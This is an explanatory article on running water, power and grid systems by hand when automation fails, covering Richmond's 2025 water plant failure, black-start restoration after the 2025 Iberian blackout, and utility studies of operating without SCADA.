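# Running power, water, transport and food systems by hand when automation fails

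## What does it take to run an automated system by hand?

Power grids, water works, railways, aircraft and food distribution depend on automatic control. Instruments measure a process, and computers compare the measurements with target values and adjust pumps, breakers, signals or engines without waiting for a person. *Manual fallback* means keeping an essential service running by having people do what the automation normally does. How hard that is depends on which part of the automation has stopped. A town water works shows this well because its physical process is simple enough to follow on foot.

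Engineers use the term *operational technology* (OT) for the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and signals, as distinct from the office computers that handle email and billing. NIST, the US standards institute, counts transport systems and building controls as OT, and says OT is found in every kind of critical infrastructure.

### A water works, from the sensors up

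Richmond, Virginia, draws its drinking water from the James River. Its treatment plant can produce 132 million gallons a day and usually produces 50 to 75 million. River water passes through settling basins and filters, then flows by gravity into the clearwell, an underground tank for filtered water. Pumps move it to tanks where chlorine has time to work, and from there to the city's reservoirs and pumping stations.

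In a works of this kind, sensors measure level, flow, pressure and chlorine at each stage. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer close to the equipment, compares each reading with a setpoint, the value the operators want, and opens a valve or starts a pump to correct any difference. This is *conventional automation*, which means control by fixed, engineered rules, as in a thermostat or a relay. The layer above the controllers is *SCADA* (supervisory control and data acquisition), which lets operators in a control room see and operate distant equipment. They watch its screens, answer alarms and change setpoints.

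When the upper parts of a control system stop, what operators can still run depends on how engineers designed the lower parts. The engineering firm Black & Veatch's *DeKalb County, GA Department of Watershed Management SCADA Guidelines and Standards* (2021) gives each pump and valve three control modes. In Remote Auto, the PLC runs the equipment by its program. In Remote Manual, an operator clicks on a screen and the PLC carries out the command. In Local Manual, an operator turns a hand switch at the equipment, which disables the PLC's commands in both the program and the wiring. Local Manual is *local control*, which means operating equipment from a panel, switch or handwheel at the site, without the remote system. An operator in Remote Manual is also working "by hand" but still needs the screen, the network and the PLC, so a utility that reports having gone to manual may mean either mode.

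If the SCADA servers in such a plant fail, Black & Veatch require the PLCs to carry on with the last good setpoint or command, so water keeps flowing. Operators can no longer monitor the plant from the control room, so someone has to walk or drive round reading gauges. As demand rises in the morning, the old setpoints become less suitable, and staff must change them at terminals near the equipment.

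If the PLCs stop as well, operators turn each switch to its hand position and do the controllers' work themselves. They watch a tank, start a pump, and stop it before the tank overflows or runs dry. Some jobs take many steps. To clean one filter by running water backwards through it, an operator has to work five valves, a pump and an air blower in the right order, and a large plant has many filters.

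Without electricity the motors stop too, and a valve moves only if somebody can reach its handwheel. This happened at Richmond's water plant at about 5:45 a.m. on 6 January 2025, when a winter storm cut the main power feed and the automatic switch to the backup feed failed. The engineering firm SEH, which investigated for the state, reports in its *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025) that the pumps that empty the clearwell stopped while gravity kept filling it. Battery units should have closed the filter valves, but they failed. The clearwell overflowed into the underground equipment rooms, which ruled out a quick restart. The city told residents to boil their water that afternoon and lifted the order five days later. All of the automation involved was conventional, with no AI.

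### The layers of control

Nearly every kind of infrastructure uses the same arrangement, under different names. Grid operators put an *energy management system* (EMS) on top of SCADA. The EMS is software for balancing generation with demand and checking network security, meaning the grid's ability to survive the loss of a line or a power station. Above that are programs that search for the cheapest or most efficient way to run the system, and now *AI systems*, software whose behaviour is learned from data, including language-model agents that plan and act.

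| Layer | At a water works | On a power grid | What people do if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | A model that flags a failing pump | A model that forecasts demand | Return to conventional software or their own estimates |
| Optimisation | Software that times pumping for cheap electricity | Software that picks the cheapest mix of power stations | Follow fixed schedules or simpler calculations, at higher cost |
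| Remote supervision | SCADA screens | SCADA and the EMS | Travel to sites, read gauges, report by radio or telephone |
| Local controllers | A PLC that holds a tank at its set level | A governor that holds a generator's speed | Start, stop and adjust each machine at the site |
| Protective devices | A trip that stops an overheating pump motor | A relay that opens a breaker on a short circuit | Take the equipment out of service |

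"Manual" operation can therefore mean losing only the top layer of this stack or all of it. A utility that switches off a forecasting model loses some money and accuracy. If it loses SCADA, it has to send people out to its sites. Real plants don't always follow this ordering, because engineers can put a learned model inside a local controller. Removing the AI system then disturbs the layer that everything above it depends on.

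### Six requirements

Manual fallback has six requirements, and Richmond ran into trouble with every one of them within a day.

The equipment must allow manual operation. Richmond's filter valves could be operated by hand, but they were on the lowest level of the plant. The Richmonder, in *Final water report released; city estimates the crisis will cost $5 million*, reported that the city's consultant, HNTB, found that water rose to two to three feet in places in under 12 minutes and that there were 22 valves to close. One operator would have had about half a minute for each valve, including walking, in a flooding basement with the power off. SEH adds that some of the plant's other filter valves cannot move without pressure from a hydraulic system.

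Running a system by hand takes more people than running it automatically, because one person at a screen can watch fifty sites, but one person with a van can be at only one of them. State health officials concluded that Richmond had too few staff on site to respond properly, as Axios reported in *Richmond's water crisis was "completely avoidable," Virginia health officials say* (2025), and SEH found no qualified electrician on the night shift.

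Those people need to have practised the procedure, not just read it once. According to Axios' *2 power outages, massive early flooding and more takeaways* (2025), Richmond's plant workers had no formal emergency training and no written training manual on site. *Skill decay* is the loss of a trained ability through lack of use. *Deskilling* is the wider loss of ability when automation takes over a task, including skills that newcomers never acquire. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation takes away people's practice but leaves them the hardest situations to handle.

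Operators also need to know the state of the system. SEH found that Richmond's SCADA displayed incorrect data until midnight on the day of the failure, and that the alarms on the plant's main electrical switches no longer reached the control room. Wrong readings can be worse than none, because an operator with a blank screen knows to go and check the equipment.

Running a plant by hand also takes working communications, both inside the plant and with people outside it. In Richmond, people were slow to use the telephone. According to Axios, nobody told the power company for an hour that the plant had lost its supply, and the state learned how bad things were about nine hours after the outage began. In a wide power cut, the telephone network may also fail.

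Finally, somebody present must have the authority to take equipment out of automatic control, cut off some customers to keep supplying the rest, or call in help before a manager has confirmed the need. The television station WTVR (2025) reported that several people who worked through the Richmond failure described a lack of leadership and little direction.

All six depend on time. In Richmond, staff had a few minutes to deal with the valves, but the water already in the reservoirs and pipes lasted until the city issued its boil-water notice, almost eleven hours after the power failed, even though one reservoir was partly out of use for building work. The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources, in *Unattended water treatment plant operation*, lets a utility run a plant remotely only if the network stores enough water for staff to respond and fix the problem. Plants that treat for acute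 contaminants must also have manual override of every operation, daily visits, standby operators, battery backup and alarms for eight kinds of problem, including flooding, but the list does not include practice at running the plant by hand.

A plant that people keep running by hand each day may have less fallback than a well-maintained automatic one, since its staff are already busy. Staff in Richmond already did a great deal by hand because equipment was broken, and SEH counted this among the substandard conditions that everyone had come to accept. The firm blamed the crisis on the utility's failure to test the battery units, and recommended more automation, with valves that close whenever power fails and generators that start automatically.

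A utility can also prepare a *degraded mode*, a planned way of running a service at lower capacity or speed after part of the system has failed. Richmond's partial production two days after the outage was not a degraded mode, because nobody had planned it.

### Work that never had a manual form

People once did much of the work that automation does now. Nasby and Davis (2023), in *Managing SCADA During a Municipal Water/Wastewater Capital Project*, recall when water operators spent an ordinary day travelling between sites to open and close valves and switch pumps. A utility could go back to that if it still had the vehicles, the valve handwheels and enough staff with practice in the work.

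Other tasks have always been too fast for people. When lightning or a fallen tree short-circuits a power line, a protective relay detects the surge of current and signals a breaker to open within milliseconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a light coming on, so no grid has ever had staff who did this job, and none could train them to do it. People also can't replace the power electronics that connect solar farms and batteries to the grid, which switch thousands of times a second. For functions like these, "running by hand" can only mean that the automatic device keeps working while people do the tasks around it.

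So the bottom layer, protection, has to be independent of the rest. Black & Veatch specify safety cut-outs wired separately from the PLC, so that they stop a motor in any control mode. If staff can no longer trust the protection, because of a fault or because an intruder may have changed its settings, they cannot do its job by hand, and the safe course is to switch the equipment off.

Richmond's valves are an intermediate case. People could close each one by hand, and could have closed all 22 on a dry day with an hour to spare, but the plant's design did not allow enough time to do the job manually. An inventory of equipment would still record the valves as manually operable.

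Grids have less slack than water works, because they store little energy and supply must match demand from second to second. An *island* is a part of a grid that runs unsynchronised with the rest, so its operators must balance supply and demand using only the generators inside it. A *black start* is a restart of a dead grid using generators that need no outside electricity.

### Why the question arises, and where AI already is

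Operators have three main reasons to want a way of working without their automation. Software and its supporting equipment fail, as they did in Richmond. Attackers get into control networks, and operators often respond with *isolation*, which means disconnecting control systems from the internet, office networks and suppliers while the service continues. And an operator may one day need to withdraw an AI system because its outputs have become unreliable, its supplier has gone, or people no longer trust it.

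How pressing the last reason is depends on how far AI has moved into control and on what counts as AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, now advise operators, together with partner agencies, to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual running. They define AI broadly enough to include the fixed logic of ordinary PLCs. By that definition nearly every water works has used AI for decades, but the question of withdrawal concerns learned systems.

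Grid companies describe AI tools mostly as aids to planning and forecasting. PJM runs the high-voltage grid across a large part of the eastern United States. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, by PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), describes one tool already in use, which reviews the paperwork of power plants applying to connect. AI tools could also plan outages, improve forecasts, check how well power stations follow instructions and help train operators. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," Khan writes.

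Elsewhere, AI tools are used closer to the controls. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) describes two US power companies that use AI in forecasting and in dispatch, the decision about which power stations run and how hard. The companies report savings that include $20 million from better dispatch and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting, which suggests what switching off such a tool would cost. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is funding more AI tools, including some to support grid operators in real time.

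CISA and ASD's ACSC describe modern programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that run small pre-trained models to spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a process in a safe state. Suppliers also build AI into control devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work. An operator who disconnects a site from the internet could lose the functions of those devices, and might not know this beforehand.

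It is harder to establish how far learned systems have entered the control of water supply. On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators opened an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, 2026). They will require reports twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). King's *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service, none of which involves operating valves. The audit does not cover transport, and it is even less clear how far learned systems have entered railway or air traffic control.

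An expert quoted in Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) believes that most utilities could not reconstruct for their regulators what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Staff who had to take over from such a system would not know what state it had left things in.

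## How is a power grid restarted after a total blackout?

A large power station needs electricity to start, because its pumps, fans, valves and control room normally run on power from the grid. CleanTechnica's *From Darkness to Light* (2025) puts this need at about 10% of rated output for a nuclear plant and 5 to 10% for a combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in one turbine and uses the waste heat to drive another. A 400 MW combined-cycle plant would therefore need 20 to 40 MW before it could send out any power. After a total blackout the grid can't supply this power, so operators have to use the few generators that can start alone to start larger ones, reconnecting customers along the way to keep supply and demand in balance.

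The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal had to be restarted after both collapsed within about 90 seconds at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW. Investigators traced the collapse to poor voltage control, which operators did partly by hand, and their account includes no AI system.

### The first generator and the path to the next

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada. Its draft rules on black start, *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (2008), class as black-start units both generators that can start without the grid and those that can keep running after losing it. Either kind must be able to put voltage on a dead busbar, the set of conductors in a substation to which the lines connect. Hydroelectric plants suit the job because they need little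 power to start. A battery or small diesel engine opens the gates, water spins the turbine, and a battery supplies the current that magnetises the rotor.

Before connecting the first generator, the black-start unit, operators open breakers across the dead network. If the breakers stayed closed, the generator would have to supply a whole region's demand as soon as it connected, and its protection system would disconnect it. With the breakers open, operators can close one at a time to build an energised path from the black-start unit to the next power station.

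The path itself causes trouble because the voltage rises on an unloaded line. A high-voltage line behaves partly like a capacitor and produces *reactive power*, which does no useful work but raises the voltage unless something absorbs it. A heavily loaded line absorbs much of the reactive power it produces, but a line with nothing connected at its far end absorbs almost none.

Connecting an unloaded high-voltage line raises the voltage much more during a black start than on an ordinary day. A 400 kV overhead line produces about 0.6 megavolt-amperes of reactive power (MVAr) per kilometre, so 100 km produces about 60 MVAr. The rise in voltage where the line connects is roughly that figure divided by the short-circuit power at that point, which measures how firmly the generators hold the voltage there. On a strong grid with 20,000 MVA of short-circuit power, the rise is 60/20,000, or 0.3%. Behind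 a single medium-sized generator with perhaps 800 MVA, it is 60/800, or 7.5%, which takes a 400 kV line to 430 kV, close to Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. The voltage at the far end of a long line is higher still, by about 5% over 300 km.

Operators have several ways to hold the voltage down. They can run the generator at reduced voltage so that it absorbs reactive power, or connect shunt reactors, large coils that also absorb it. Most reactors are either on or off, so they give only coarse control. Operators can also choose a shorter or lower-voltage line. When Spain began sending power to Portugal that evening, it first used a 220 kV line, and the first 400 kV line followed more than two hours later. Connecting some customers at the far end of the line also helps.

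Nuclear plants are among the first to have outside power restored, although they cannot help start other plants. A reactor shuts down when the grid fails, but its fuel keeps producing heat, so the cooling pumps must keep running. Emergency diesel generators power the pumps at first. Operators want to restore outside power quickly so that the diesels can return to reserve.

### Why customers come back in small blocks

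Once the first generator is running, operators have to keep the frequency at 50 Hz in Europe or 60 Hz in North America. The frequency depends on how fast the generators spin. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the energy stored in the rotors, so the rotors slow down and the frequency falls.

When the frequency falls on a normal grid, hundreds of generators each raise their output a little. On a small island of restored grid, operators usually set one unit to return the frequency to exactly 50 Hz and keep the others at fixed output, because if two units were set that way, small differences between their measurements would push load back and forth between them. The frequency of the whole island therefore depends on one machine with limited room to raise or lower its output.

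The size of the block of customers that operators connect decides how hard that machine has to work. The initial fall in frequency is

rate of fall = (block × frequency) / (2 × inertia constant × capacity online)

The *inertia constant* is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning rotors could supply the generators' full rated output. Take an island with 250 MVA of generators online and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. The rotors store 4 × 250 = 1,000 megajoules. A new block of 10 MW draws 10 megajoules a second, or 1% of the store. Because the stored energy depends on the square of the speed, losing 1% of the energy costs only half a percent of the speed, which is where the 2 in the formula comes from. Half a percent of 50 Hz is 0.25 Hz, so

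10 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 250) = 0.25 Hz per second.

Suppose operators reconnect a 10 MW block of customers to an island, a section of the grid running separately from the rest, that is powered by a hydroelectric unit. If the turbine's output stayed constant, the frequency would fall from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in about four seconds, and automatic relays on the Spanish grid would start disconnecting customers. After about ten seconds it would reach 47.5 Hz, below which generators no longer have to stay connected. The turbine does respond, but when its gates open wider, the water in the pipe takes time to speed up, and the power dips briefly before it rises. A 50 MW block would make the frequency fall five times as fast, at 1.25 Hz per second, and reach 49 Hz in less than a second. The relays would then disconnect customers whom the operators had just reconnected, or the generator would trip and the island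 would go dark again.

PJM, the eastern US grid operator, tells its member companies that no block of load should exceed 5% of the generating capacity already synchronised. In the example, that limit is 12.5 MW, so the 10 MW block is within it. The table uses an inertia constant of 4 seconds throughout.

| Capacity online | Initial fall from a 10 MW block | Largest block under the 5% rule |
|---|---|---|
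| 250 MVA | 0.25 Hz per second | 12.5 MW |
| 1,000 MVA | 0.063 Hz per second | 50 MW |
| 5,000 MVA | 0.013 Hz per second | 250 MW |

Connecting a block of load equal to 5% of an island's capacity makes the frequency fall at an initial rate of about 0.31 Hz per second, whatever the island's size. Restoration can therefore speed up as the island grows, because each large power station that joins makes the next blocks bigger. Twenty 5% blocks use the island's whole capacity, restoring 250 MW at the start and 5,000 MW later on.

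Operators also have to guess how much power a block will draw when it is reconnected. Normally, only some of the refrigerators, freezers and air conditioners on a street are running at any moment. After several hours without power, everything they cool has warmed up, so their thermostats switch them all on together. Motors also briefly draw several times their normal current as they start. A district that drew 10 MW in the morning may come back at 20 MW, which is 8% of capacity in the example and doubles how fast the frequency falls. Operators therefore reconnect smaller areas than the morning's readings would suggest and wait for demand to settle before adding more.

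Rooftop solar panels also make demand harder to predict. They switch off when the grid fails and restart automatically once the voltage has been steady for a while, so demand on the grid can fall again some minutes after a reconnection. Spain's distribution companies could not see the output of installations under 1 MW in real time, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. De Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León who reviewed the European investigators' summary, lists the lack of information about these small generators, and of control over them, among the main problems in the restoration.

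Reconnecting customers helps operators stabilise the grid as it restarts. A thermal power station can't run steadily below a minimum output, so it needs enough demand to use that output. Demand also holds down the voltage on lightly loaded lines. For some hours, operators therefore choose which customers to reconnect according to what the generators need. The North American standard treats restoration from black start as complete once the need to control frequency and voltage no longer determines which customers to reconnect next.

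### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Spain's restoration plan divides the mainland into seven zones, each to be rebuilt from hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power. The Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A* (June 2025) gives the most detailed account of how the plan went in the 2025 blackout. Three main islands restored most of the grid, two with power from France, in Catalonia and the Basque Country, and one in the south with power from Morocco. Smaller islands grew from hydroelectric plants in Galicia, in Asturias and Cantabria, and along the Duero. By 15:30 Spain had eight black-start islands running, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), which summarises the European investigators' first report.

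French power reached the substation at Hernani, in the Basque Country, at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse. The first customers, around the border town of Irún, got power back at 13:07. They drew 31 MW, about 0.1% of what Spain had lost.

Operators can reconnect larger blocks of demand when they have a link to a large live grid. The lines from France linked Spain to the continental grid, whose rotors store hundreds of times more energy than those of any Spanish power island. A block of 31 MW hardly changes the frequency of a system that size, so near the French border operators were mostly limited by voltage and by what the lines could carry. Morocco's much smaller grid supplied 100 MW from 13:04, but that connection tripped at 14:34 and operators had to restart the southern island.

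All the Spanish nuclear plants had a secure outside supply by 14:46, two and a quarter hours after the collapse. The first thermal power station connected at 15:14, which is an ordinary delay. Shortly before the blackout, while the grid was still live, the grid operator had asked several plants how soon they could connect, and the shortest time offered was an hour and a half.

Operators then connected the islands to each other. To connect two islands, they bring the frequencies and voltages close together and close the breaker when the two are in step. If they close it at the wrong moment, a heavy surge of current flows between the islands and can damage generators or trip them. The Duero and Basque islands joined at 17:49. The Asturias-Cantabria island joined the Basque one at 18:43, the south joined the Duero at 19:32 and the centre at 19:40, and the Catalan and Basque islands connected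 at 19:53. The main islands had taken more than five hours to become stable enough for the first connection, and the rest took two more.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, announced at about 17:00 that power had returned to parts of ten regions, most of them in the north or near a border. Parts of Madrid, Valencia, Murcia and Castile-La Mancha followed about an hour later. The number of thermal stations online rose from one at 15:14 to 13 at 21:20, 21 at 23:32 and 31 at 03:09. About half of the demand had returned by late evening, ten or eleven hours after the collapse, and nearly all the rest by 07:00. The second half came back faster than the first, but by much less than the table would allow. Once blocks can be large, the time it takes to heat up and connect power stations probably limits how fast the grid recovers.

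Portugal could get outside power only through Spain, so it had to rely on its own plants for the first six hours. Industrial News' *After Iberia's blackout, the race to build fault-resilient infrastructure is on* dates the first re-energising, from the Castelo de Bode hydroelectric plant, to 12:45. Power from France arrived through Spain at 18:36 and gave the Portuguese grid the continental frequency. More lines followed through the evening. A faulty breaker delayed one from 21:39 until 02:37. Another was out of service for maintenance when the blackout began, so that work had to end before anyone could energise the line.

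The usual restoration times of 12 hours for Portugal and 16 for Spain are for the transmission grid, the high-voltage network that feeds the local ones. The Portuguese grid was back at 00:22 and the Spanish at 04:00 on the day after the collapse. In Spain, 99.95% of demand was restored by 07:00, but the operator did not count the supply as fully restored until 14:36, 26 hours after the collapse. Even so, Bialek (2026), in a presentation at Cambridge, calls the restoration relatively quick and notes that many areas had power much sooner.

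The Spanish government's committee credits much of the speed of Spain's recovery to early power from France and Morocco. Operators used it to feed the combined-cycle plants, which then supplied the grid. A country without such connections could not expect to recover as quickly with the same plan.

### Black-start units that did not start

During the restart after the Iberian blackout, some of the units that were supposed to start without power from the grid failed to do so. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, which covers the European investigators' final report of March 2026, mentions these failures and communication problems involving local distribution companies and large users. Power Peak Digest adds that certain lines tripped repeatedly, and de Simón Martín writes that some areas were difficult to keep stable. None of the three sources identifies the units or their faults.

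The investigators' recommendations on restoration cover black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on their report by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators. Digital Substation describes the testing proposal as a mandatory black-start test every three years and after any significant change to a unit's automatic voltage regulator or protection.

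The second condition matters because a change of that kind can leave a unit able to run normally on a live grid but unable to start a dead one. On a live grid, other generators hold the voltage and the unit only has to follow it. When the unit energises an empty line alone, it has to set the voltage itself and absorb the reactive power that the line produces, and a protection setting that never mattered before may trip it. The fault would not show in daily operation, and a test every three years could leave it undiscovered for most of that time, so testing straight after the change is more useful than testing more often.

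Texas came close to needing its black-start units in February 2021, when extreme cold shut down power stations and gas supplies across the state. The grid's frequency fell so far that the operator, ERCOT, was less than five minutes from losing much of its remaining generation. Federal and industry investigators later found that most of the state's black-start units had broken down, run at reduced output or failed to start during the storm. A unit that passes its test on a mild day can still fail in the weather that causes a blackout. A 2023 review examined the restart plan's dependence on natural gas, whose wells and compressors often need electricity.

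More frequent testing would catch a wrong setting, but it would do little for a fuel supply that fails in the same storm as everything else. To guard against that, the generating unit needs protection against cold and a store of fuel on site.

### What the rules require

NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (currently EOP-005-3) applies to the companies that operate the transmission grid, generator operators, and any line owner or distribution company that has a part in the restoration plan. Black-start units must pass a test at least once every three calendar years, the same interval that the European investigators now propose. The unit must start in isolation and energise a busbar, but if it can't energise one on the day, the operator may show in another way that it could. The test does not include carrying a long empty line or picking up customers, the stages at which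 an island is most likely to fail. Grid operators check those parts of the plan separately, at least every five years, and may use computer simulation.

Control-room operators must have restoration training every year. Field staff who would have to do unusual switching during a restoration, and the people who start the black-start units, must have at least two hours every two calendar years. Two hours is enough to go through a procedure once, but it seems very unlikely to keep anyone practised for a job that most of them will never do for real and that might have to be done at night without working telephones.

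Europe has no common requirement for grid operators to train on simulators or be certified, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI, an American research institute, did the review for Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities that have power stations in Spain and an interest in who is blamed for the Iberian blackout. Whether a common rule exists doesn't depend on their view of the blackout, though. National operators may still train to a high standard without one.

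Great Britain sets deadlines for restoring power. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) sets out its duty in its *Electricity System Restoration Standard*. By 31 December 2026, it must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours of a national blackout, and all demand within five days. NESO measures this against peak demand in each of seven regions, which is a harder target than demand on an ordinary spring day. Ofgem, the energy regulator, monitors progress.

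Spain would have met these limits easily. Britain would find it harder, because all its links to other countries are direct-current cables. It has no alternating-current lines like those that brought French voltage to Hernani within minutes. Spain's direct-current link from France did not begin to deliver power until 15:59, more than three hours after those lines. A British restart would depend much more on domestic units and on starting several power islands early. NESO's *Assurance Framework 2026–27* asks transmission companies whether they are confident they can carry out at least two local restoration plans in each region within two and a half hours of NESO declaring a national outage.

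Generators without a black-start contract also have duties, including a test of how quickly they can reconnect after separating from the grid. Some of the supporting rules will not be ready when the standard takes effect. NESO expects to send Ofgem one related change to the Grid Code, the technical rules for everyone connected to the system, for a decision in late spring 2027. It had wanted the change in force when the standard takes effect but did not regard that as critical.

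## Can a grid be restored and run without its control computers?

Operators normally follow a restart on SCADA and, as the grid grows, check it with the EMS. In autumn 2016, ten months after attackers cut off power in parts of Ukraine by taking over such systems, staff of FERC, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, began to study what utilities would do if they lost both systems during a blackout. Working with NERC, they read the plans of eight grid companies and visited each one. In the results, published in 2017, all eight said they could carry out their restoration plans without SCADA or EMS, but that it would take longer.

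### Restarting by telephone and paper

The early steps of a restart depend less on the control computers than the later steps do. Black-start units, and the power stations they start next, need no signal from SCADA. Power station staff control each island's frequency with their own equipment and can report the frequency by telephone. If an attacker had damaged the digital controls of the generator controlling an island's frequency, the companies would use another generator or rely on another island.

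Without SCADA, control room operators can't monitor substations or switch their breakers remotely, so they have to send crews. One company has already decided which substations skilled staff would occupy round the clock, which they would inspect on fixed routes, and which they would visit only for a reason such as storm damage. At a substation on the restart path, a crew member takes instructions by radio or telephone and operates the breaker on site, and the crew then reports the voltage, any damage and the charge left in the station's battery. Once the switching is done, some companies send line maintenance or construction workers to read the meters so the skilled crew can move on. Only protection specialists connect islands, which are sections of the grid running separately from each other.

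The control room then has to work out the state of the grid from these calls. Substation meters generally show amperes, while control rooms work in megawatts, so operators keep conversion tables. For a three-phase line the power is √3 × voltage × current, so 500 A on a 230 kV line is 1.73 × 230 × 500, or about 199,000 kilovolt-amperes (199 MVA). One company appoints a "communicator" to organise the readings. Some companies have "pinners", who mark breaker positions and live lines on paper diagrams with coloured pins or pens. Most use a spreadsheet that adds up the load and spare generating capacity on each island, which helps operators decide how many customers to reconnect next. FERC's staff suggest keeping a laminated copy in case the computers are down.

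Reconnecting customers is much harder without control computers. Reconnecting too large a block of customers at once can pull a small island's frequency down within seconds, but control room operators find out only when somebody at the power station telephones. They therefore have to talk with the substation crew and the power station before and after the breaker closes for each block.

Batteries limit how long crews have to restore the grid, because a substation's breakers and protective relays need power during a blackout. The companies had typically designed their batteries to last at least eight hours, but all eight companies expected a full restoration after a widespread blackout to take more than a day, even with SCADA. Crews can make a battery last longer by switching off nonessential equipment. Some companies have also put generators with stored fuel at every substation on the restart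 path. One pointed out that a fuel contract is of little use if the depot's pumps have no power or the delivery trucks are behind electric garage doors.

Most companies plan 12-hour shifts, which they can extend to 16 in an emergency. Few substations have food, water or toilets for long stays, and nearby hotels may have no power either. Most companies expect crews to have trouble getting through traffic, and one has arranged for helicopters.

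The eight companies themselves judged that they could restart a grid without SCADA. FERC's staff examined documents and questioned engineers but did not watch anyone do it. The staff had looked for companies with a reputation for competence and experience of major disruptions, so the eight are probably better prepared than the industry as a whole. Most had never included the loss of SCADA in their restoration drills. The few that had done so found gaps they had not seen on paper. They wanted security escorts for crews, refresher training for people who do not normally read substation meters, and better forms for recording the readings.

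### Running on after the restart

If a utility's control computers stay down, it still has to run the grid after restoring it. The North American Transmission Forum, an association of grid companies, addresses this problem in *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) and calls its approach a "spare tire". The forum assumed that utilities in several regions had lost both their main and backup control systems for several days. It identified eleven capabilities that operators would need and asked a limited number of companies to rank them.

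| Rank | Capability | What it gives the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | External voice communications | Contact with neighbouring utilities and emergency services |
| 2 | Internal voice communications | Contact with the company's own staff |
| 3 | Area control error calculation | The gap between what a region should supply and what it does |
| 4 | Frequency telemetry | A live reading of frequency |
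| 5 | Transmission monitoring and control | The state of lines and breakers, and the means to switch them |
| 6 | Generation dispatch and automatic generation control | Orders to power stations to raise or lower output |
| 7 | Personnel deployment | People at substations in place of the devices that send readings |
| 8 | State estimation and contingency analysis | A calculated picture of the whole grid, and a test of what the next failure would do |
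| 9 | Interchange scheduling | Agreed flows of power between regions |
| 10 | Off-line power flow analysis | A model of the grid on a separate computer |
| 11 | Load and wind forecasting | An estimate of demand and wind output in the coming hours |

Voice communication is the first priority because people need it to replace most of the other lost functions. A company with telephones but no software can still collect readings and order switching, but its crews can do little for the wider grid if nobody can reach them. However, the companies in the 2017 study expected mobile networks to be overloaded in a blackout, and some worried about satellite capacity. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that, after the communication failures of the Iberian restart, the European investigators want grid operators and key generators to have at least 24 hours of voice communication that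 does not rely on public networks.

The third item shows why running a grid is harder to do by telephone than restarting it. *Area control error* tells a regional operator how much to raise or lower its generation:

error = (actual export − scheduled export) + K × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

K is how many megawatts of help the region should give for each hertz of deviation. Suppose K is 1,000 MW per hertz, the region is exporting 450 MW instead of the agreed 500, and the frequency is 59.98 Hz instead of 60. The error is −50 + 1,000 × (−0.02), or −70 MW, so the region has to generate 70 MW more. The arithmetic is easy, but an EMS repeats it every few seconds with readings from every line that crosses the region's border, and sends the corrections straight to the power stations. Someone working by telephone would have to add up readings taken minutes apart. Some of the companies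 that FERC's staff visited have a backup program for this one calculation, with its own data feed.

Companies also lose the EMS programs that test what would happen if another line or generator failed. These programs matter little early in a restart, when most of the grid is dead, but much more once the islands have joined. Engineers can type field readings into a separate model, and one company hoped to update such a model every several hours. Some operators would keep their islands apart if they could not tell what had brought SCADA down, so that a second failure would black out a smaller area.

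Companies cannot run a grid by hand indefinitely because, according to the North American Transmission Forum, they have too few staff and the work is inefficient. The people reading meters at substations would also have to repair the grid and deal with ordinary faults. Staffing one post round the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is two people working 84 hours each in an emergency, or four people on 42-hour weeks. A company with one person at each of 100 substations would need 200 people at first and 400 to continue for months, not counting control room staff. The forum therefore expects operators to do fewer tasks by hand as time passes.

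### Ukraine in 2015, and a harder test

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, erased data on the companies' computers and jammed a call centre with false calls. Operators could no longer close the breakers remotely, so the companies sent crews to close them by hand, and power was back within about six hours. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* that more than two months later the control centres were still not fully working and staff were operating breakers at the substations.

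The Ukrainian crews showed that people can restore supply by hand after an attack, but their job was easier than a black start. The national transmission grid was still running, so closing a breaker connected customers to a strong, live system, and the crews did not need to build islands or limit the size of each block. Zetter warned that many American control systems had no manual backup. The eight companies in the 2017 study would dispute that for their own substations.

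The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried something much closer to a black start in its Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS) programme, which ended in 2020. DARPA wanted utilities to be able to restore power within seven days of an attack too large for their usual recovery plans. In exercises on Plum Island, off Long Island in New York, utility crews and researchers tried to restart a small grid while another team attacked it. For the November 2018 exercise, the organisers assumed the blackout had already lasted for weeks, so the substation batteries were flat.

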